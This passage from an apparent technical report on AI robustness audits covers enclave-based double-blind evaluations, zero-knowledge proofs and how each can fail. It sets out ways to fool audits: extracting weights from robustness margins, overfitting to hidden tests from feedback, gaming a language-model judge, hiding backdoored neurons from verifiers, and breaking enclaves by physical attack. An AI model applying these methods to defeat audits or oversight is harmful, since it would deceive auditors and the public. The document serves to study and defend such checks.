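An enclave usually protects one customer from the cloud company that owns the machine. In a double-blind audit, two parties that don't trust each other share the enclave, so each needs to know what the other's code will do with its secrets. They may not be able to find out by reading each other's code, because Google's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it may contain trade secrets.

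The partners' joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), proposes a way around this, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes in detail. Each side breaks its code into small units and may hide some of them from the other. The hidden units can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network. A program checks this when each side submits its code. An evaluator can then approve code it can't read, because that code has no way to send the prompts out. The enclave runs only after both sides approve, and they agree in advance who will receive the results.

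AVERI used prompts from the unreleased reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its audit, then gave Google a confidential report. The partners published the method but no safety score, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model is.

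The pilot didn't fully match the design. Google's code for running the model relied partly on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace. As a result, neither the evaluators' inspection nor the approved list could cover all of the code, which AVERI knew and accepted.

AVERI also had to trust Google's cloud service. Google publishes the expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But the builds use private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild a particular version and confirm its hash. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report, so Google was part of the system meant to check its own conduct, as well as being the developer and the machine's owner.

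*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's own account, says that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. It doesn't mention these limits, which appear only in the technical report. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, but an auditor couldn't have independently confirmed that it didn't.

The published accounts don't mention any jailbreak tests. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as measuring resistance to prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal behaviour. MLCommons explains that experts wrote these prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and it has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, so AVERI's audit seems to have measured how the model handles plain harmful requests. The Singapore prompts may have included some attacks, but the accounts are not detailed enough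 to tell. The pilot shows that a double-blind audit of a small commercial model is possible, but it isn't evidence that the model is robust.

A robustness audit could use the same setup with a list of secret jailbreaks. Letting experts adapt each prompt to the model's previous answer would be harder, because they would need a live encrypted connection to the enclave. The Attestable Audits protocol already gives users one, so this seems feasible.

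The technical report puts the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements, and says that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. The next goal is to run enclaves across several machines, which the largest models would need.

### Looking inside the model

Casper and colleagues suggested an interface for analysing a model's internal signals, but it would let the developer record the auditor's methods. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes moving the interface into an enclave. The auditor's code could read selected internal signals but not the weights, and a filter on everything leaving the enclave would limit how much of the model the auditor could reconstruct.

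Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has worked out such a design. Its interface would let an auditor read activations (the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next) and steer the model by changing them while it runs. It would also provide input gradients.

Access to gradients and steering could both improve a robustness audit. An auditor could use gradients to search for the most damaging typos in a discharge summary, as Raja and Tuwani did, without receiving the classifier's weights. It could use steering to suppress signals associated with being tested, as Apollo Research wants, and see whether the chatbot still refuses. The attestation would show which steering code had run, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on the developer's account.

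The 2026 proposal describes the hardware as ready for use and the interface as a concrete design that still needs building and testing. Some of the interface now exists. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain ran the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.1 in an enclave with vllm-lens, UK AISI's open-source tool for reading activations, and demonstrated controls on who can access what. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so the output filter has not yet been used to protect a developer's secret weights.

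Running the tool in an enclave took 33–38% longer than running it outside one, but that figure excludes the slowdown from the tool itself. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave, nearly five times as long as normal.

A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. The slowdown occurs because the tool has to switch this recording off to copy out activations. It then has to send the instructions one by one, and in an enclave each one has to cross the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording for unmeasured layers, which should recover some of the speed. Even at a fifth of normal speed, the method would be fast enough for many audits.

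### A language model as the auditor

Some parts of an audit require reading and judgement. An open-weight language model running in the enclave could handle these parts. It would read both sides' secrets, and only its verdict would leave the enclave. The two sides would agree on its instructions in advance, and a simple program could limit the output to "yes" or "no". For example, the model could compare the developer's filter rules with the auditor's jailbreaks and report whether the rules cover them. A working prototype exists, though not for robustness audits.

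Both sides can inspect an open-weight judge, which helps them trust it, but each can also practise fooling it. A developer could try thousands of phrasings on its own copy until it finds one that reliably produces a favourable verdict, then put that text in its documents. A closed judge would be harder to practise on, but the two sides would have to trust whoever built it. For now, a model judge seems better suited to pointing out problems that people can check than to issuing certificates.

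### How attackers break enclaves

Enclaves are most vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite BadRAM, a 2025 attack in which a tampered memory module makes two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD responded with firmware updates. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with a device that cost them less than $1,000. They extracted the secret keys used to sign attestations from fully updated Intel machines, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU enclaves too. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

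This reply is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who worries mostly about hackers and other customers and can rely on the cloud company to guard the building. In a robustness audit, the developer has a reason to cheat and may own the building, which would let it work on the machine for as long as it likes. With a stolen signing key, it could run the audit on an ordinary computer, read the tests, make up a score and sign a certificate that looks exactly like one from an enclave.

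Running the audit in a data centre that neither side controls would make this much harder, but both sides would have to trust its staff. Casings that detect tampering may eventually help. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, as an open challenge.

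Side-channel attacks infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or patterns in the encrypted memory, and often need no physical contact. Chip makers can fix some of these weaknesses with updates. Because an attestation identifies the firmware and software, an auditor can refuse to use a machine that lacks these updates. Published certificates can't be updated, so a relying party needs to check whether anyone has since found a weakness in the version the audit used.

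Ordinary software mistakes may be a more common problem. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed a WhatsApp service that uses AI to process private messages inside AMD and Nvidia enclaves. It found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has far more security engineers than most auditors, so a small audit organisation that builds its own enclave software should expect to make similar mistakes.

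Outside reviews help, but they can leave out parts of a system. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's service for processing personal data in sealed hardware. The review excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform the service runs on. A relying party told only that an enclave system has "passed a security review" could easily miss such an exclusion.

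### Who has to be trusted?

A relying party can check either a zero-knowledge proof or the result of an attested audit without seeing the weights, but a false result could pass for different reasons in each case.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Audit in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the tests | Developer and auditor | Auditor only |
| What a relying party checks | The proof | The chip maker's signature and the software's hash |
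| What has to hold | The mathematical assumptions and the proof software | The chip, its signing key, the enclave software and the physical security of the machine |
| What a cheating developer needs | A flaw in the proof system | A stolen signing key or a flaw in the enclave |
| Time for a 1,000-prompt chatbot test | About 36 hours (13 billion parameters) | About 45 minutes (8 billion parameters) |

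*Double Blind Evals* claims that its method provides cryptographic guarantees. This is true of the encryption and signatures, but the guarantees also depend on hardware that somebody might open. In a zero-knowledge proof with sound rounding, owning the computer doesn't help the developer cheat.

Using several brands of enclave reduces dependence on one chip maker. If the audit produces the same result on Intel, AMD and Amazon hardware, a developer would have to break all three to fake it. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes secrecy worse, because breaking any one of the three is enough to expose the weights and the tests. An auditor with valuable jailbreaks might therefore choose a single well-guarded machine, and an auditor using patient records that must not leak might avoid the developer's premises altogether.

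For the hospital classifier, a zero-knowledge proof may be worth the extra time if the hospital can let the developer see the sampled records. For a large chatbot with secret tests, an enclave is currently more practical. Its certificate should list the chip, the firmware version and the owner of the machine, because the result depends on all three.

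## What do audits and certificates leak?

A secure protocol hides everything except its agreed output, but that output can reveal secrets. Suppose two colleagues use such a protocol to compute their average salary. If the answer is $40,000 and one of them earns $35,000, she can work out that the other earns $45,000, even though the protocol worked perfectly.

The usual definition of security allows a protocol's result to leak information. SecureCROWN computes a robustness bound using secret shares. Song and colleagues prove that an auditor could simulate everything it sees during a run from its own inputs and the final result, so the messages reveal nothing more. The proof does not limit what the auditor can work out from that result, or from many results combined.

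### Recovering the model from its margins

SecureCROWN gives the auditor the numerical bound on the margin for any image and distance ε the auditor chooses, so the auditor can pick inputs to learn about the model's weights instead of its robustness.

If ε is so small that no ReLU can switch, the input stays within one of the regions where the network is a weighted sum. CROWN's lines then match the ReLUs, and the bound is:

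bound = w · x + b − ε × (sum of the absolute values in w)

Here x is the image, w contains one number per pixel and b is a constant. As ε shrinks towards zero, the last term disappears and the bound approaches the exact difference between the two classes' scores.

The one-neuron network from the zero-knowledge example shows how little the auditor needs. Above x = 0.5 its margin is 0.7 − x. Queries at 0.60 and 0.65 return 0.10 and 0.05, and those two points fix the slope at −1 and the constant at 0.7. A digit image has 784 pixels, so w and b contain 785 unknown numbers, and the auditor needs 785 queries:

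1. Choose an image and a tiny ε, and record the margin.
2. Raise one pixel slightly and record the new margin. The change in the margin, divided by the change in the pixel, is that pixel's entry in w.
3. Do the same for each of the other 783 pixels.
4. Subtract w · x from the first margin to get b.

The auditor can confirm that it stayed within one region by predicting the margin at a new point and checking the prediction with one more query. The protocol's rounding adds some error, but larger steps reduce this error if they stay in the region.

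At SecureCROWN's published speeds for the smaller digit networks, the 785 runs that cover one pair of classes would take between about 80 seconds and 2.2 hours. Nine pairs are enough to work out the other pairs, so the map for all ten digits takes 7,065 runs.

That map describes the network in one region only, but an auditor can learn more by also mapping neighbouring regions. In a network with one hidden layer, w changes by a multiple of a single neuron's incoming weights when that neuron switches on. Subtracting the w on one side of the switch from the w on the other therefore gives those weights, up to a scale factor. For 20 hidden neurons this would take roughly 16,500 runs plus a search for the switching points, and deeper networks need more work.

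The developer can count the runs but can't see the queries, and the count may not look suspicious. An honest audit that tests each of 1,000 digits against nine rival classes takes 9,000 runs, more than the 7,065 needed for the map.

### Replacing the number with a verdict

If the protocol returned only "robust" or "unknown", each run would reveal at most one bit. This would slow the leak but not stop it. Suppose a margin is known to lie between 0 and 1, its true value is 0.1, and the auditor may ask whether it is at least some threshold. The auditor asks about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and gets "no" each time. The auditor then asks about 0.0625 and gets "yes", so the margin lies between 0.0625 and 0.125. Each question halves the remaining range, so 20 questions locate the margin to within one part in a million.

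Even with the threshold fixed at zero, the auditor can vary ε to find the value at which the verdict changes. If no neuron switches within that distance, this value is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values in w. Finding it for 785 images takes about 15,700 verdicts and gives the auditor the local map, except for its overall scale. An attacker doesn't need the scale, because it doesn't affect where the model changes its answer.

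If ε were fixed as well, the auditor could still adjust the image until the verdict changed. Restricting who chooses the inputs is more effective. If the hospital draws the discharge summaries at random and the auditor can't alter them, the auditor can't tailor them to an attack.

The two sides could also agree to add up the verdicts on secret shares and reveal only the total, such as 800 robust summaries out of 1,000. A total between 0 and 1,000 contains about 10 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for separate verdicts. The auditor must not be able to rerun the protocol with one summary left out, because the difference between the totals would reveal that summary's verdict.

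### Bounds as a guide for attackers

An attacker can also use a robustness bound to learn where not to look. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on certified image classifiers that uses the certified radius.

While the classifier still gives the right answer, the certified radius marks an area that contains no adversarial inputs. The attack jumps straight past the edge of this area and stores the areas around all the points it has already tried.

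Once the classifier gives a wrong answer, the attack uses the certified radius around the altered image to make the change smaller and harder to notice. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, so a wrong answer can have one too. The attack can therefore move back towards the original image by almost the full radius and still succeed. For example, if it first succeeds at a distance of 1.6 from the original, where the certified radius is 0.3, it can move to just above 1.3, get a new radius and move again.

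Cullen and colleagues tested this on smoothed classifiers for three image collections. They compared it with several attacks that ignore the certificates, including PGD, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts an image along the gradient. The table shows results for noise with σ = 0.5. The "smallest change" column gives the share of attacked images on which each method made the smallest change of all the methods tested.

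| Images | Attack | Success rate | Median change | Smallest change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Uses certificates | 90% | 2.02 | 73% | 0.34 s |
| MNIST digits | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 19% | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Uses certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 4% | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet photographs | Uses certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 84% | 4.49 s |
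| ImageNet photographs | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 13% | 51.46 s |

On digits and CIFAR-10, the certificates made the median change only 7 to 10% smaller, but the search was several times faster. The median fell much more on ImageNet, though this may overstate the gain because the medians cover only successful attacks. The new attack failed on more images than PGD did, and those may have been the harder ones. The new attack also did better than PGD on a small digit network with a different kind of bound, so smoothing certificates aren't the only ones that can help an attacker.

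The certificates still hold, because every successful attack lies outside the certified radius. An honest auditor can also use the method to check how conservative a bound is. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial changes it found were typically 56% larger than the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows σ and the share of noisy copies of the input assigned to each class can calculate the radius even if it is hidden. They acknowledge that an attacker could still train a copy of the model and compute radii from it, and they leave the question of how well the remedy works to later work. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certifications.

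FairProof proposes giving each customer a personal proof, but a customer who receives a distance with every decision can use it to plan an attack. A proof for one fixed ε reveals less. A statement that a classifier is provably robust on at least 77.8% of summaries reveals almost nothing about any particular summary, so it is safe to publish.

### Copying a model through permitted access

Attackers don't need a robustness bound to carry out model extraction, which means reconstructing a model or a working copy of it from its outputs. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes how attackers can collect thousands of questions and answers from a language model and use them to train a copy at a fraction of the original cost. They can then look for weaknesses in the copy before attacking the original. This is a particular concern for robustness because practising on a copy doesn't trigger the developer's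 monitoring.

In April 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish the copying of AI models by foreign companies, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). An auditor is less likely than these companies to copy a model, but it often has better access than a customer does. It may receive log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token), internal signals or gradients.

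*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to limit the total information that leaves the developer's system. In one example, an evaluation partner may query a model freely but may receive only 100 responses with detailed log-probabilities. Das is an independent inventor, and the document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft has no official status.

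An attestation can show that the right software is running, but not whether the partner is still entitled to another response. In Das's design, the model computes each response inside a protected area, where a separate check compares the request with the agreed terms, including the model, the type of output and its destination. The system then increments a protected counter and releases the response. If the limit is 100 responses, the system may still compute the 101st, but it doesn't release it.

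Most of the design deals with ways to cheat the counter. An attacker could restore an old copy of the system from when the count was 20, so the counter has to be stored where restoring the system can't reset it. Two requests could arrive together when only one response is left, so the system has to reserve the response before releasing it. It also has to reject reused permissions and block other ways for data to leave, such as debugging tools and direct transfers between GPUs.

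These requirements are sensible, but the sample implementation doesn't meet all of them. It keeps its count in an ordinary database, which has no hardware protection against being reset, and it doesn't close off the other hardware exits. A developer might also have to pay to use the design, because *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026) lists a pending patent application and allows for a licence fee.

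Choosing what to count matters as much as having a counter. Suppose a language model's last layer computes scores for 100,000 possible tokens from 5,000 internal numbers. Only about 5,000 complete lists of scores can then be independent, so an auditor can find the model's width, the number of internal numbers, by collecting lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. One hundred lists are far too few for this, but 100 responses of 500 tokens each, with a list for every token, provide 50,000. Das leaves the unit to each deployment, so a contract has to specify the amount of data per response as well as the number of responses.

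A strict limit on how much data the auditor receives gives the developer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the auditor's methods. One thousand pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26 GB at 16 bits each. The auditor can't reconstruct the weights from so little data, provided nothing leaks through the hardware's side channels. The auditor could still learn something small and valuable, such as whether a filter blocks a certain phrase.

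### How a developer learns hidden tests

Information also leaks from the auditor to the developer. Even if an enclave hides the tests, the developer can fit its model to them using the results.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the auditor tells the developer only whether a model got more than half of them right. The developer submits models that guess at random but always give the same guess for the same question. About half of them pass. The developer keeps the ones that passed and reverses every answer of the ones that failed. Each of the resulting models is now right on about 51.3% of the hidden questions, on average. Their majority vote does much better:

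| Models submitted | Score of the majority vote on the hidden test | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | About 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | About 79% | 50% |

A real audit would have a higher pass mark, which random guessing would never reach. A dishonest developer could instead start with a model close to the pass mark and vary a few of its answers in each submission.

Honest developers can do the same thing by accident if they keep the changes that raised the score and drop the rest. Each new model then depends on the hidden test through the earlier results, so the usual confidence calculations no longer apply. If the developer had fixed all 1,000 models in advance, the auditor could be 95% confident that every score on the 1,000 questions was within about 7 percentage points of its true value, but the score of the majority vote above is off by 29 points.

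Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many models and see a score each time. They note that under the usual rules the error in these scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. When they simulated an attack, the accuracy of an ordinary leaderboard fell quickly. But they found little overfitting in data from a real competition, so the damage probably depends a lot on whether anyone is trying to cause it.

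### Counting the feedback in bits

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple way to correct for feedback about a hidden test. A developer that has received k bits of feedback could have received at most 2^k different messages, each leading it to submit a particular model. If the test would wrongly pass any one model fixed in advance with probability at most β, the chance that it wrongly passes the submitted model is at most 2^k × β.

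Suppose an auditor wants to support the claim that a chatbot fails at most 0.1% of the time. This normally takes about 3,000 clean prompts, but the developer has already received 20 pass-or-fail verdicts on the same hidden prompts. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of verdicts, so the auditor has to divide the permitted error of 5% by a million and needs about 16,900 clean prompts to support the same claim. Each extra bit of feedback adds about 693 prompts.

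The auditor needs far fewer clean prompts if the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier verdict is a failure, so the developer could have listed all its attempts in advance. For up to 20 attempts, the auditor can then use the simpler correction for testing 20 versions, which takes about 6,000 clean prompts. The simpler correction doesn't work if the developer keeps submitting new versions after a pass, as most developers do.

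Detailed feedback requires many clean prompts. If the auditor reports separate verdicts on five topics in each of 20 rounds, the developer receives 100 bits, and the auditor needs about 72,000 clean prompts. The auditor may be able to generate that many automatically, but experts can't write that many jailbreaks.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reduces the feedback without limiting the number of submissions. It publishes a new score only if the model beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the score can improve only about 20 times, so most submissions reveal very little.

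In a simulated attack, the Ladder kept the error small, but its worst-case guarantee requires a large test set. Under that guarantee, the published score after 1,000 submissions could still be off by about 36 percentage points with 1,000 test questions, or 7.5 points with 100,000. For a typical collection of hand-written attacks, the guarantee is too weak to use in a certificate.

A developer can also evade any limit by submitting under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require roughly ten times as many questions. An auditor therefore has to know which companies are submitting versions of the same model.

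### What the remedies cost

Each way of limiting these leaks makes the certificate less informative or the audit more expensive.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Model and tests | A narrow pass looks the same as a comfortable one |
| Query budget | Model | Fewer tests, so a weaker claim |
| Added noise | Model and tests | A less precise result, and some good models fail |
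| Single-use tests | Tests | New tests for every audit |
| Delayed disclosure | Tests | Known weaknesses stay open for longer |

A verdict is the best default for a public certificate because it limits leaks about both the model and the attacks. Its main drawback is that the developer learns too little to fix the model, unless the auditor also gives the developer a private report and retires the tests described in it.

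Query budgets can weaken a chatbot audit. If the developer allows 300 prompts instead of 3,000, a test that finds no failures supports a failure rate of at most 1% instead of at most 0.1%. Budgets on detailed outputs, such as log-probabilities, do less harm because the auditor can still send as many ordinary prompts as it needs.

Adding noise to a margin protects it only if the protocol also limits the number of queries. If the protocol adds fresh noise each time, an auditor that repeats the query 100 times and averages the results reduces the noise to a tenth. Noise can also make a robustness bound false by raising a negative margin above zero. To keep the bound sound, the protocol must only lower the margin, so some robust inputs will fail certification.

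For hidden tests, noise can be more useful. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method compares a model's score on open training data with its score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are. Otherwise, it gets the hidden-set score with noise added. The auditor can answer a very large number of questions this way as long as most models don't overfit, but far fewer if the developer is trying to overfit.

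Single-use tests give the least biased estimates, since no earlier result can influence a model's performance on them. They suit the hospital classifier because new discharge summaries arrive every day, though each audit still needs permission to use the summaries and correct codes to check the classifier's output against. For the chatbot, the auditor could keep a few jailbreaks that are hard to develop for repeated use inside an enclave, and generate fresh variations of easier attacks for each audit.

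Delaying disclosure protects tests the auditor wants to reuse, but it is hard to justify when a jailbreak gives real help with a weapon. The auditor should report such a jailbreak immediately. For less serious failures, the auditor could describe the type of weakness immediately and withhold the exact prompts until after the next audit.

Whichever remedies the auditor uses, the certificate should state how many versions the developer submitted and what the developer learned about each result. For example, 3,000 prompts without a failure support a failure rate of at most 0.1% if the model passed on its first attempt, but only a limit of 0.2% if it passed on its twentieth and the developer was told only that the first 19 had failed.

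## Why can a valid certificate still fail to protect a deployed system?

A system can fail in use even if the developer and the auditor were honest and the proof was correct. The certificate may cover a narrower claim than its users think, or a slightly different system from the one that is running.

### A wrong answer can be robust

A robustness bound guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer, but not that the answer is right. In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that the usual description of these bounds obscures this limit. Researchers tend to call the certified radius the distance to the nearest adversarial input, which assumes that the starting input is clean and correctly classified. That assumption is safe in a research paper, where the correct labels are known, but nobody has the label in deployment, so the radius is only the distance to the nearest change of answer.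 If an attacker has already altered the input, that change may lead back to the right answer.

One example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, every image, even pure static, would get a certified radius of about 0.34. Each certificate is correct because no change to the image can change the answer, but the classifier is useless.

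Cullen and colleagues conclude that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal for a user. Attacked images might tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie close to a point where the answer changes, but the researchers describe this as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it.

An attacker can also break that rule on purpose. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) created images that a certified classifier mislabels but certifies with a large radius. Most attacks keep the total change to an image small, but theirs allows a large change that is smooth and similar across the colour channels, so it looks like a difference in lighting. Against smoothing, the attack adjusts the image until the classifier gives the same wrong answer on most of 400 noisy copies.

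| Images | Noise σ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The attack clearly worked on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. On ImageNet, attacked images had smaller radii than natural ones at two of the three noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes there to save computation. They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained to have provable bounds. At a distance of 8/255 per pixel, about 33% of attacked images were misclassified but certified, compared with 28 to 29% of natural images that were correctly classified and certified.

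The certificates are still true. But suppose a hospital automatically accepted disease codes with a large certified radius and sent the rest to its staff for review. An attacker who could make large changes could then get wrong codes accepted without review.

### When the attacker's reach is limited

A bound is much more useful if the attacker can't go beyond the certified distance. Suppose an attacker can change only one character of a discharge summary x, producing x′. If the classifier is provably robust to any one-character edit of x′, it must give x the same answer, because x is one such edit away. The hospital can't tell whether anybody attacked the summary, but it knows that an attack couldn't have changed the classifier's answer.

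Cullen and colleagues accept this but note that the answer may still be wrong. An audit on cases with known answers addresses that problem by estimating how often the classifier is both right and provably robust. If it is both on at least 77.8% of summaries, an attacker limited to one edit can't push its accuracy below that figure, even though the hospital doesn't know which answers are right.

Whether attackers are really limited to one edit depends on the hospital's security. Somebody who can change a letter in a summary can usually add a sentence too. The limit is more believable if software enforces it, for example by letting outsiders fill in only one short field.

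The bound's distance measure also has to fit the attack. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel covers an attacker who changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, but not one who changes a single pixel by 0.2. Cullen and colleagues add that such certificates are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts an image.

They also agree in principle with the objection that some protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make buyers neglect other defences. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with privacy guarantees, so this effect is plausible but not established. This risk is a good reason to state the limits of the claim on the certificate itself.

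### Exact proofs on inexact hardware

Most robustness proofs assume exact arithmetic, which deployed networks rarely use. They usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) and rounds it to 2²⁴. Reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the same calculation gives 1.

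In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point rounding errors to refute robustness claims about honestly trained networks. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that looks for the true worst case instead of a pessimistic bound, so its verdicts have no margin for rounding error.

1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just certified it.
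2. They used MIPVerify to find the altered image, within the permitted distance, on which the network came closest to changing its answer.
3. They changed that image's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, keeping the changes that helped, until the network's answer changed.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of running each network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The most vulnerable of the five was a fast method with larger rounding errors, which failed on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so here its pessimistic bounds prevented false certificates.

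A pessimistic certifier can still issue false certificates, though. Murray tested a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and comes with a formal proof of correctness. For three normally trained networks, a search found false certificates only at distances of at most about 0.000002. At the distances people use, between 0.141 and 0.3, the search found none for ordinary test images.

Murray then altered the weights of the digit network. He added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. The search refuted 24 of those certificates, and it could easily have missed others. On a similarly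 altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

The fix is to calculate how far rounding could move the network's scores anywhere within the certified distance, and to require a margin large enough to cover that as well. Murray's version takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. On most of the networks tested, it reduced certified accuracy only slightly. A machine-checked proof covers the mathematics but not the program that applies it.

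Even a bound that allows for rounding may assume the wrong order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the order depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (how many inputs are processed together). They built digit classifiers with a hidden neuron that detects the order or precision of a sum and switches the network to wrong answers. On a GPU, using the same library for both batch sizes, one of these networks classified 98.11% of digits correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time.

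All eight verifiers tested, including two from the CROWN family, missed two of the planted backdoors. Switching between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers was enough to trigger one of them. The other did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, so it shows a gap in the verifiers more than a practical danger.

An honest developer wouldn't build such a network. For normally trained models, Murray's results suggest that rounding matters mostly when the margin is close to zero. But a certificate that relies on a mathematical bound should name the number format, library, hardware and batch size. Szász and colleagues have no general solution and expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same sum in any order, but converting a model to whole numbers introduces rounding of its own, as in PANDA.

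### A missing check in the proof

A zero-knowledge proof system first translates the claim into a set of equations called a circuit. If the developer of the proof software leaves out a necessary equation, the system can accept a false claim even though the cryptography works correctly.

In PANDA's rounding step, for example, a prover that rounds 327 thousandths down to 32 hundredths has to prove that the remainder is between 0 and 999. Without that check, it could claim a result of 5 with a remainder of 27,700, because the equation would still hold (100 × 327 = 1,000 × 5 + 27,700). The prover could therefore choose almost any value for a number that affects the robustness bound.

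Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 security flaws in zkSNARK systems, most of them from professional audits of blockchain software. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those were missing or insufficient constraints like this one. The most common cause was a mistake in translating ordinary program logic into equations. In other cases, programmers reused a piece of a circuit without knowing that it relied on checks elsewhere.

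The usual repair is to add the missing check, especially on the permitted range of a number. Chaliasos and colleagues also recommend better documentation, programming languages that check types, and tools that search circuits for gaps. They had no working exploit for many of the flaws and knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack. But Xue, Zhou and colleagues write in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) that attackers have used circuits with missing constraints to forge transactions.

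Proofs about neural networks contain a huge number of range checks. Each one makes the proof slower, so developers have a good reason to remove some. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y both lie between 0 and 10. Either range check can be removed safely, because the equation and the other check imply it. But removing both would let x be 1,000 and y be −990.

Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a constraint from a circuit only if the remaining constraints still imply it. On circuits from two widely used frameworks, it removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and cut proving time by a third. This is a much safer way to gain speed than trimming a circuit by hand. But the tool can't add a constraint that was missing from the original circuit, so an auditor still has to review that circuit.

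### Random numbers from a hash

Many proofs rely on a random challenge from the verifier, such as the list r in the earlier test of whether D is the product of B and C. If the proof is for the public, no verifier is present to choose r. The developer instead computes r by hashing everything it has committed to, so it can't know r before it fixes its claim. This is called the Fiat-Shamir transform.

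The test can be fooled if the software leaves part of the claim out of the hash. If it leaves out D, the developer can compute r first and then choose a false D that passes. For example, if r is (2, 3) and the true row of D is (1, 4), the correct result is 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14. A false row of (7, 0) also gives 14.

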